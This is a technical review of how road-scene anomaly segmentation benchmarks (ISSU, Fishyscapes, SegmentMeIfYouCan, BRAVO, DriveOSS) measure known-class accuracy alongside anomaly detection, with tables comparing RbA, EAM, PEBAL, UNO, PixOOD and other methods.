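StreetHazards images don't look much like photographs. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) introduced ISSU, a collection of real street scenes from India. Its test images have labels for the 19 Cityscapes classes and for anomalies. The static set has 980 separate photographs, and the temporal set has 1,140 frames from short dashcam videos.

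An object counts as an anomaly if it falls outside the 19 Cityscapes classes and lies on the road or within two metres of it. Examples include tyres, water tanks, animals, fruit stalls, piles of stones and deep potholes. Seven annotators spent two months on the labels. Auto-rickshaws also fall outside the Cityscapes classes, but Laskar and colleagues label them void because they are so common in the training images. In the static set, anomalies cover 2.18% of the pixels and known classes cover 89.6%.

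Laskar and colleagues trained each method twice, once on 3,436 anomaly-free images of Indian streets for in-domain tests and once on Cityscapes for cross-domain tests on Indian streets. They report closed-set mIoU, with anomalies counted as void, and open-IoU at two thresholds: one that catches 95% of anomalous pixels, with no limit on false alarms, and one that flags 5% of known pixels, with no limit on missed anomalies.

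A developer can set the second threshold using ordinary street images, but needs labelled anomalies to set the first. ISSU's validation images contain none, so Laskar and colleagues presumably set the 95% threshold on the test images, which would not be possible for a vehicle in use.

Three of the methods are new here. PixOOD applies a statistical test to each pixel's DINOv2 features. EAM gives an anomaly score to each region that Mask2Former proposes and then combines these scores into a pixel map. UNO adds an extra class for outlier data to a Mask2Former network and combines that class's score with the network's uncertainty about the known ones. These are the in-domain results on the static set:

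| Method | Outlier data | AP | FPR95 | Closed-set mIoU | Open-IoU, 95% of anomalies caught | Open-IoU, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | No | 75.7 | 73.4 | 73.1 | 36.4 | 66.4 |
| RbA | Yes | 79.1 | 3.9 | 72.9 | 67.8 | 66.5 |
| EAM | No | 77.1 | 5.9 | 73.4 | 66.5 | 67.4 |
| EAM | Yes | 76.8 | 4.2 | 73.8 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| PEBAL | No | 69.9 | 9.2 | 73.1 | 64.2 | 67.2 |
| PEBAL | Yes | 64.5 | 4.4 | 72.9 | 67.8 | 67.1 |
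| UNO | Yes | 71.4 | 3.0 | 73.7 | 68.4 | 65.9 |
| PixOOD | No | 20.3 | 39.4 | 65.8 | 47.8 | 60.9 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 32.0 | 66.9 | 53.9 | 31.5 | 49.5 |

### What outlier data changes

Outlier training barely affected closed-set mIoU. It lowered RbA's and PEBAL's by 0.2 points and raised EAM's by 0.4, and because these are single runs, either change could be chance. Its effect on the final map's open-IoU depends on the threshold. At the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels, outlier training raised open-IoU by 31.4 points for RbA, 3.6 for PEBAL and 1.9 for EAM. At the threshold that gives 5% false positives, it changed open-IoU by no more than 0.2 points for any of the three.

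RbA's large gain comes from a small number of difficult anomalies. Without outlier data, RbA already catches 93.6% of anomalous pixels when it flags 5% of known ones. To catch 95%, it has to flag 73.4% of known pixels, which lowers open-IoU by 30 points. Pictures in the supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* show that the detector misses some anomalies wholly or partly, and that a threshold low enough to catch enough of them also flags most of the image. With outlier training, RbA catches 95.9% of anomalous pixels when it flags 5% of known ones, so it reaches 95% without needing such a low threshold.

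Many of the difficult anomalies seem to be in dark or wet scenes. On the daytime images in the static set, RbA's FPR95 is 5.6 without outlier data and 3.4 with it. On the 132 images taken at dawn, at night, or in rain or fog, the figures are 97.4 and 74.4. Laskar and colleagues don't report open-IoU by lighting, but a test in daylight alone would probably have shown a much smaller benefit from outlier training.

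Laskar and colleagues adapted PEBAL to the Mask2Former architecture that RbA uses, and the two methods have identical closed-set mIoU in all eight reported settings. The RbA and PEBAL rows apparently come from the same networks with two different anomaly scores. If so, comparing the rows isolates the effect of the anomaly score, but the results don't test PEBAL's own training loss.

The choice of anomaly score has a large effect on open-IoU. Without outlier data, RbA's score has the higher AP, 75.7 compared with 69.9, but PEBAL's keeps 27.8 more points of open-IoU at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels. A developer who chose between the two by AP and closed-set mIoU would pick RbA and get a far worse segmentation map at that threshold.

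For the better detectors, setting the threshold to catch 95% of anomalous pixels lowers open-IoU less than setting it to flag 5% of known pixels. UNO flags only 3.0% of known pixels at the first setting, so the second adds false alarms and lowers its open-IoU from 68.4% to 65.9%, a loss of more than one point for each additional percent of known pixels flagged.

PixOOD has to flag 39.4% of known pixels to catch 95% of the anomalous ones, and relabelling the flagged pixels lowers its mIoU from 65.8% to 47.8%. Most of these false alarms must lie off the road, since its FPR95 is only 4.3% when Laskar and colleagues evaluate just road and anomaly pixels. Relabelling only the flagged pixels on or near the road might preserve much more of PixOOD's label map, but Laskar and colleagues don't report open-IoU for that rule.

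On the dashcam frames, whose image quality is lower, catching 95% of anomalous pixels reduces known-class accuracy far more. RbA's closed-set mIoU is 57.8% with or without outlier data, but outlier training raises its open-IoU at this threshold from 5.5% to 41.7%. PEBAL's open-IoU rises from 7.8% to 46.2%, while EAM's rises only from 6.1% to 6.7%. At 5% false positives, all six versions have an open-IoU between 54.3% and 55.7%, and EAM with outlier data catches more anomalous pixels than RbA, 84.4% compared with 76.6%. EAM's difficulty is again with the last few anomalies, so it would be the better choice for a vehicle where missing them is acceptable.

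### Unfamiliar streets

When the networks are trained on Cityscapes instead of Indian streets, meeting the 95% requirement makes most of the label map wrong. UNO has a respectable closed-set mIoU of 68.1%, but relabelling reduces it to 12.0%. The table gives cross-domain results for the static set. All the methods except PixOOD use outlier data. The "anomalies caught" column shows the share of anomalous pixels caught at the 5% setting.

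| Method | FPR95 | Closed-set mIoU | Open-IoU, 95% of anomalies caught | Open-IoU, 5% false positives | Anomalies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 92.9 | 68.1 | 12.0 | 65.6 | 79.1 |
| EAM | 95.4 | 66.8 | 7.9 | 63.4 | 71.7 |
| RbA | 80.7 | 57.5 | 11.9 | 55.1 | 78.9 |
| PEBAL | 64.9 | 57.5 | 34.2 | 55.4 | 79.7 |
| PixOOD | 73.7 | 56.3 | 20.4 | 52.8 | 33.2 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 79.8 | 50.6 | 26.4 | 48.2 | 69.0 |

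UNO and RbA find about 80% of anomalous pixels while flagging at most 15% of known ones. Lowering the threshold further finds almost no more anomalies until most of the scene is flagged. The networks evidently classify the remaining anomalies as known objects as confidently as they classify actual known objects, so no threshold can separate the two.

At 5% false positives, by contrast, the loss on known classes is smaller on unfamiliar streets than on familiar ones. UNO loses 2.5 points on unfamiliar streets and 7.8 in the in-domain test, while RbA loses 2.4 and 6.4. This is probably because the networks mislabel more pixels on unfamiliar streets and many false alarms fall on those pixels, where they reduce accuracy little or not at all. The other reason to distrust the small loss is that UNO misses a fifth of the anomalous pixels on unfamiliar streets (last column), compared with 3.1% in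 the in-domain test.

### The same number of false alarms, a different loss

Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) tested a newer detector, *SAFe*, on ISSU. It models the density of frozen DINOv3 features separately for each known class, then uses the segmentation model SAM3 to turn the resulting scores into whole segments. It needs no outlier data. On the dashcam frames, after in-domain training, SAFe has fewer false alarms than PEBAL when both catch 95% of anomalous pixels, but its final map is much worse.

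| Method, dashcam frames | FPR95 | Closed-set mIoU | Open-IoU, 95% of anomalies caught | Open-IoU, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | 19.0 | 56.7 | 17.3 | 37.8 |
| PEBAL with outlier data | 24.7 | 57.8 | 46.2 | 55.7 |

In the last column, PEBAL loses 2.1 points and SAFe loses 18.9, although both detectors flag exactly the same share of known pixels.

The difference must lie mainly in which pixels they flag. SAFe uses SAM3 to outline road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky, and gives everything inside those outlines the lowest anomaly score in the image. This prevents false alarms over a large part of the scene, but a 5% false-positive rate must then come almost entirely from the other 14 classes. If the five protected classes covered three quarters of the known pixels, for instance, the detector would flag a fifth of the remaining known pixels, which include cars, people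 and traffic signs. Scoring whole segments could make this worse, since one wrong score can cause an entire car to be relabelled.

Suppressing false alarms on large surfaces is an efficient way to improve FPR95, but it does nothing for the small classes that make up most of the mIoU average. Delić and colleagues don't publish class-by-class results that would confirm this explanation, though it fits the results on the static set. SAFe's FPR95 there is 17.7%, less than half of PixOOD's 39.4%, and their closed-set scores are close, at 64.5% and 65.8%. Yet with 95% of anomalous pixels caught, SAFe's open-IoU is 23.7%, about half of PixOOD's 47.8%.

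### Why Mask2Anomaly's closed-set score is low

Before any pixels are relabelled, Mask2Anomaly's closed-set mIoU in the in-domain test is 53.9%, 19 points below RbA's. The outlier loss is unlikely to explain this gap, since outlier training lowered Mask2Anomaly's mIoU on Cityscapes by only 1.57 points.

The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* describes a frozen ResNet-50 backbone for Mask2Anomaly, while RbA and PEBAL use Swin-B and EAM and UNO use the larger Swin-L. A frozen backbone cannot adapt to the look of Indian streets, and the cross-domain results suggest that this limits Mask2Anomaly's closed-set accuracy. Switching from Cityscapes to Indian training images raised RbA's closed-set mIoU by 15.4 points, from 57.5% to 72.9%, but Mask2Anomaly's by only 3.3, from 50.6% to 53.9%.

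The frozen backbone may not fully explain Mask2Anomaly's 53.9%. With the same backbone, Mask2Anomaly reached 78.9% on Cityscapes, only about three points below RbA. Laskar and colleagues used each method's published settings, and settings tuned for Cityscapes may have suited Mask2Anomaly badly on a more cluttered dataset. Training it on ISSU with a Swin-B backbone, and reporting mIoU before the outlier training, would separate these causes. Until someone does so, the 53.9% is poor evidence of how much Mask2Anomaly's approach to anomalies reduces accuracy.

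### What a small difference can conceal

Laskar and colleagues warn that a detector can make closed-set mIoU and open-IoU equal by detecting nothing. The open-IoU formula would still produce a slight difference, because it counts missed anomalies as false positives for the known classes, but anomalies are so rare that the difference would be barely noticeable.

In Laskar and colleagues' results, the 5% setting lowers Mask2Anomaly's mIoU by 0.7 points, from 34.0% to 33.3%, when it is trained on Cityscapes and tested on the Indian dashcam frames. At that setting, it detects only 33.2% of anomalous pixels. UNO loses 2.6 points on the same frames but detects 70.4%. Mask2Anomaly would be the better system if judged only by the loss in mIoU, even though it detects far fewer anomalous pixels and has a much lower open-IoU. Laskar and colleagues therefore recommend reading open-IoU together with the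 share of anomalies detected or the false-positive rate.

Open-IoU also does not measure what share of the pixels relabelled "anomaly" are actually anomalous. On ISSU's static set, RbA with outlier data catches 95% of anomalous pixels, or about 2.1% of all pixels. It also wrongly flags known-class pixels that make up about 3.5% of all pixels, so only about 37% of the flagged pixels with valid labels are anomalous, even though this is one of the best results on the benchmark. Without outlier data, only about 3% of them are anomalous.

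In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) apply open-IoU to laser scans, in which each measured point gets a label instead of each pixel. They recorded the scans in Germany in clear weather, rain, snow and darkness. They set the anomaly threshold to catch 95% of anomalous points in validation scenes and keep it fixed for the test scenes. On the test scenes, the best system, LIDO, has a closed-set mIoU of 41.0% and an open-IoU of 23.0%. Its IoU for the anomaly class is only 1.07%, so nearly everything it labels as an anomaly is something else.

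Open-IoU and anomaly IoU can also move in opposite directions. When Yan and colleagues added camera images to one of the laser-only networks and used the RbA score, open-IoU rose from 9.6% to 11.3%, while anomaly IoU fell from 0.32% to 0.21%. Closed-set mIoU, measured before relabelling, also fell, from 31.1% to 28.5%. Open-IoU presumably rose because the combined system's false alarms at the fixed threshold removed fewer correct labels.

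## Which benchmarks report both scores

Fishyscapes lists a closed-set mIoU for each method, so readers can check for a loss of known-class accuracy. They can't do this with SegmentMeIfYouCan, the other widely used road-anomaly benchmark, because it lacks the labels needed to compute closed-set mIoU.

| Benchmark | Labels on the test images | Known-class score |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static and Web | Known classes and pasted anomalies | mIoU on the original Cityscapes images |
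| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Known, anomaly, void | The same mIoU |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, RoadAnomaly21 | Not anomaly, anomaly, void | None possible |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, RoadObstacle21 | Drivable road, obstacle, void | None possible |
| BRAVO | Known classes in five of six subsets, anomalies in two | mIoU, as one of six parts of a "semantic" score |
| StreetHazards and ISSU | Known classes and anomalies | Closed-set mIoU and open-IoU |

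### Fishyscapes: mIoU in a side column

Blum and colleagues argue that anomaly detection should not greatly reduce segmentation accuracy, so they report each network's mIoU on the Cityscapes validation images, although they did not set out to rank segmentation networks. They also report whether each method needs retraining and whether it uses outlier data. Teams have to declare any outlier data they use, and the organisers check the declaration against the team's publication.

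The ranking depends on AP, so a low mIoU does not lower a method's position. Dirichlet DeepLab had the highest AP on Lost and Found in 2019 even though its mIoU was almost ten points below the baseline's. That loss appears only in a side column.

The column is also easy to inflate because teams can train on the public labels of the Cityscapes validation images. Nvidia probably did this for the DeepLabv3+ weights that score 90%.

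Fishyscapes does not report open-IoU, but its organisers could in principle compute it on the same images as AP in Static and Web. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that these images are Cityscapes scenes that already had full labels before Blum and colleagues pasted in the anomalies. The correct class of nearly every remaining pixel is therefore known. The organisers could not do this on Lost and Found, where the labels separate anomalies from known objects but do not distinguish a wall from a pedestrian.

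### SegmentMeIfYouCan: no labels for the known classes

The RoadAnomaly21 test set has the same limitation. Chan and colleagues labelled each pixel in its 100 photographs as "anomaly", "not anomaly" or "void". If a network labels a pedestrian "road", the benchmark cannot count the mistake, because both classes are "not anomaly". If the detector flags the pedestrian as an anomaly, the benchmark counts a false alarm but does not record whether it fell on a person or the sky. The benchmark can therefore measure FPR95 but neither closed-set mIoU nor open-IoU.

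RoadObstacle21 is even less of a test of known-class accuracy. Its task is to find anything on the road that a car should not drive over, whether or not the object belongs to a known class. A pedestrian on the road is therefore an obstacle, and labelling the pixels "person" does not improve the score. In practice, the photographs show objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, which are also anomalies. Everything outside the road is void, so mislabelling buildings does not affect a network's score.

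Teams submit predictions for the test images, and Chan and colleagues compare them with private labels. It is unclear whether a submission must also report a Cityscapes mIoU. Any such score would come from different images, so Chan and colleagues could not use their own test set to check it.

Some of the benchmark's other measures have confusing names. For example, sIoU is an adjusted intersection over union for connected anomalous regions, and it does not measure accuracy on the known classes. Unlike ordinary IoU, it does not penalise a detector for covering two neighbouring anomalies with a single region. RWTH Aachen's *OoDIS* (2024) extends the labels of SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes Lost and Found to separate individual anomalous objects. This allows a stricter test of detection, but OoDIS does not add labels for the 19 known classes.

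Adding known-class labels to RoadAnomaly21 would take a moderate amount of work, at least 150 hours for its 100 photographs at the Cityscapes rate of more than an hour and a half per image. Annotators would also have to decide how to label unfamiliar surroundings, since Chan and colleagues collected the photographs from the web and many look quite different from German streets.

### BRAVO: both scores in one index

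The 2024 BRAVO challenge ranked networks on a combination of known-class and anomaly scores. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, by the organisers Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), reports nearly 100 submissions. For each image, teams submitted a map of class labels and a map of the network's confidence in them. Lower confidence counted as a higher anomaly score.

The test images are divided into six subsets. One has real scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and another uses the SegmentMeIfYouCan images. The other four contain Cityscapes validation images altered with artificial raindrops, lens flares, random backgrounds, or inserted objects from 26 unfamiliar classes. Anomalies appear in the SegmentMeIfYouCan subset and the one with inserted objects.

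From these images the organisers calculated two scores, each a harmonic mean. The harmonic mean of $n$ numbers is $n$ divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and low values pull it down more than they would an ordinary average. The anomaly score $A$ combines AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve, and 100 minus FPR95. The semantic score $S$ combines six measures on pixels without anomalies:

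- closed-set mIoU
- 100 minus the calibration error
- AUROC for telling correctly labelled pixels from mislabelled ones
- 100 minus the false positive rate for the same task when the threshold accepts 95% of correct pixels
- the area under the precision-recall curve for finding correct pixels
- the same area for finding mislabelled pixels

The BRAVO index is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

$$\text{index} = \frac{2SA}{S + A}$$

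Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024), in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, describe the winning entry and list all the scores for 18 entries. Their own networks used DINOv2 with either a single linear layer or a Mask2Former decoder to produce the labels. Two of them share the largest DINOv2 backbone. With the linear layer, $S$ was 70.0 and $A$ was 83.4, so the index is 2 × 70.0 × 83.4 / 153.4, or 76.1. With Mask2Former, $S$ was 49.7 and $A$ was 92.1, which gives about 64.5.

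The table compares them with three other entries. It also gives the ordinary average of $S$ and $A$ to show the effect of the harmonic mean.

| Entry | mIoU | Semantic score | Anomaly score | Ordinary average | BRAVO index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest DINOv2, linear | 77.6 | 70.0 | 83.4 | 76.7 | 76.1 |
| Largest DINOv2, Mask2Former | 78.2 | 49.7 | 92.1 | 70.9 | 64.5 |
| Smallest DINOv2, linear | 66.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
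| PixOOD with a DeepLab decoder | 69.3 | 46.1 | 83.5 | 64.8 | 59.4 |
| PixOOD with a ResNet-101 DeepLab | 43.2 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 61.4 | 61.2 |

The Mask2Former entry had the highest mIoU and the highest anomaly score of the 18 entries, yet it came seventh. The smallest DINOv2 network finished above it, even though its mIoU was almost 12 points lower and its anomaly score more than 21 points lower. An ordinary average would have put the Mask2Former entry slightly ahead of that network, but well behind the linear version with the same backbone.

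Most of the difference comes from the confidence measures. The Mask2Former entry was good at labelling pixels and detecting anomalies, but poor at giving low confidence to its mistakes on known classes. Its score for finding mislabelled pixels was 23.2, compared with 45.1 for the smallest DINOv2. If the semantic score were mIoU alone, the Mask2Former entry would have won with an index of about 84.6, ahead of the actual winner at 82.0.

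### How little mIoU counts in the index

The winning entry had an mIoU of 76.7 and an index of 77.9. Suppose its mIoU fell by ten points, about the largest loss on Fishyscapes in 2019, and nothing else changed. Its semantic score would fall by about 1.6 points and its index by only one point. A gain of less than three points in the anomaly score would offset the drop in the index. The index therefore includes both scores but could still hide a large trade-off between them.

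Lower accuracy can raise a network's score on the measure for finding mislabelled pixels, because random guessing scores 20 for a network that mislabels 20% of pixels but only 5 for one that mislabels 5%. Kerssies and colleagues suspect that this is why their more accurate networks did worse on it. The effect may also explain part of the odd result at the bottom of the table, where the ResNet-101 version of PixOOD beat the other version despite a lower mIoU and a lower anomaly score. The ResNet-101 version made many more mistakes and scored 58.5 for finding them, against 23.5 for the other version.

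Vu and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between semantic and anomaly scores across the submissions. This is weak evidence about how mIoU relates to anomaly detection, because five of the six parts of the semantic score depend on confidence.

Using one confidence map for both tasks also puts some anomaly detectors at a disadvantage. The organisers' RbA baseline had an AUROC of 47.0 for telling correct pixels from mislabelled ones, slightly worse than guessing. If its confidence came from the RbA score, RbA's design may explain this result, because it treats class boundaries as familiar and segmentation networks make many of their mistakes there. A vehicle could use separate scores for anomalies and for doubtful labels, but the BRAVO submission format accepts only one.

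The confidence measures have an advantage over mIoU alone, because a detector that gives low confidence to large areas of correctly labelled road will usually lower the semantic score but leave closed-set mIoU unchanged. However, the index does not apply a threshold, so it does not show how much accuracy a vehicle would lose by relabelling those pixels.

BRAVO's rules also exclude the usual form of outlier training, which pastes COCO objects into street scenes. The first track allowed training only on Cityscapes, and the second only on a fixed list of seven driving datasets that doesn't include COCO. The challenge permits backbones pretrained on large image collections, such as DINOv2. Its results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about backbones and decoders, but very little about how outlier training with COCO objects affects a network.

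UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025), the page for the next edition, describes a new third track for networks trained only on synthetic images. That edition keeps the two earlier tracks, the 19 Cityscapes classes and the six subsets, five of which still test known-class accuracy in conditions harder than ordinary Cityscapes.

### One entry, several networks

Neither edition's published rules require a team to use the same network for every image. In 2024, Kerssies and colleagues describe the best entry from another team, PixOOD YOLO, as a combination of several specialist models. The scores for each subset suggest how it worked:

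| Subset | ResNet-101 DeepLab version | DeepLab decoder version | PixOOD YOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, rain, snow and night | 55.7 | 48.4 | 55.7 |
| Random backgrounds | 64.9 | 56.2 | 64.9 |
| Lens flares | 65.0 | 43.6 | 65.0 |
| Raindrops | 63.3 | 36.4 | 63.3 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | 53.2 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Inserted objects | 63.2 | 56.4 | 56.4 |

PixOOD YOLO's scores match those of the first version exactly on the four subsets without anomalies and match those of the second version on the two with anomalies. It apparently used one network for ordinary scenes and another for scenes with unfamiliar objects. Its index was 67.8, higher than the 61.2 and 59.4 of the two networks on their own.

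A vehicle could do the same if it could reliably tell which network to use, but it would have to decide before knowing whether the scene contained an anomaly. Choosing by subset would avoid this problem, but readers cannot tell from the scores alone which approach the team took. Vu and colleagues' summary omits this entry and lists the ResNet-101 version as the best PixOOD result in that track.

Combining networks on every image is less questionable, because both scores come from the same output. One team averaged the class probabilities of Mask2Former and HMSA, a network that was strong on known classes and weak on anomalies. HMSA alone had an index of 36.0, and the best combination reached 61.1. But such a system has to run all its networks, and the index does not include running time. Fishyscapes times segmentation and anomaly detection together, which would at least show that a system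 with two networks is slower.

### What each reporting rule can hide

Listing mIoU in a side column, as Fishyscapes does, makes a large loss on familiar streets easy to see. The column may not show a loss in fog or in another country, such as the 9.7 points that entropy maximisation lost on the harder images, and it shows none of the damage from relabelling. A team could also take mIoU from one network and AP from another if nobody checks which weights produced which number. DenseHybrid's published results come from different networks in this way, although Grcić and colleagues say so openly.

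A combined index makes it harder to win by doing well at only one task. HMSA's semantic score of 70.6 was higher than the challenge winner's, but its anomaly score of 24.2 left it near the bottom. However, a single number doesn't show whether a method did worse on one task than the other. An index of 70 could mean 70 on both tasks, or 58 on known classes and 88 on anomalies. BRAVO solved this by publishing the component scores, but the ranking still depends on how the organisers weighted them.

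Of the three, open-IoU at a stated threshold is the hardest to report using incompatible results, because it requires class labels and anomaly detections in one map of the same image. On ISSU, it revealed RbA's large drop without outlier data, which a separate column for known-class accuracy would have missed. A detector that finds almost no anomalies can still score well, so the share of anomalies detected has to be reported as well. The threshold also has to be one that a vehicle could set without labels for the test images.

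Under any of the three rules, readers can measure the effect of changing the network's weights only if the benchmark also reports the original network's mIoU. A network with an mIoU of 80% after outlier training may have had 80% or 83% before it. A better architecture can hide this loss, as it did for Mask2Anomaly. If a column shows which methods retrain the network, readers can see where retraining may have lowered mIoU, but not by how much.

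### What recent papers report

The scores a paper reports seem to depend on the labels in its test sets. Of five works from 2025 and 2026 that test road-scene methods, four report closed-set mIoU. Laskar et al. and Delić et al. report it on ISSU, and Yan et al. report it on the laser scans of DriveOSS. All three also report open-IoU, which these datasets allow. Rai et al. tested their dual-stream adapter on separate anomaly sets and measured mIoU on Cityscapes. He et al. report only anomaly scores for VL-Anomaly, although their method might change the predicted labels.

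These five papers were selected for their relevance to anomaly detection and known-class accuracy, and three of them introduce or use datasets designed to test both, so four out of five is probably higher than the rate among road-anomaly papers in general. Papers that follow SegmentMeIfYouCan have less reason to include mIoU. The appendix on evaluation metrics in *OoDDINO* (2025), for example, covers false positive rate, AP and three component-level measures, all of which describe the anomaly map.

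Leaving out mIoU does little harm for a strictly post-hoc detector. It matters more when a method trains part of the segmentation network or changes how it assigns labels, because readers then cannot tell whether better detection came with lower accuracy on the known classes.
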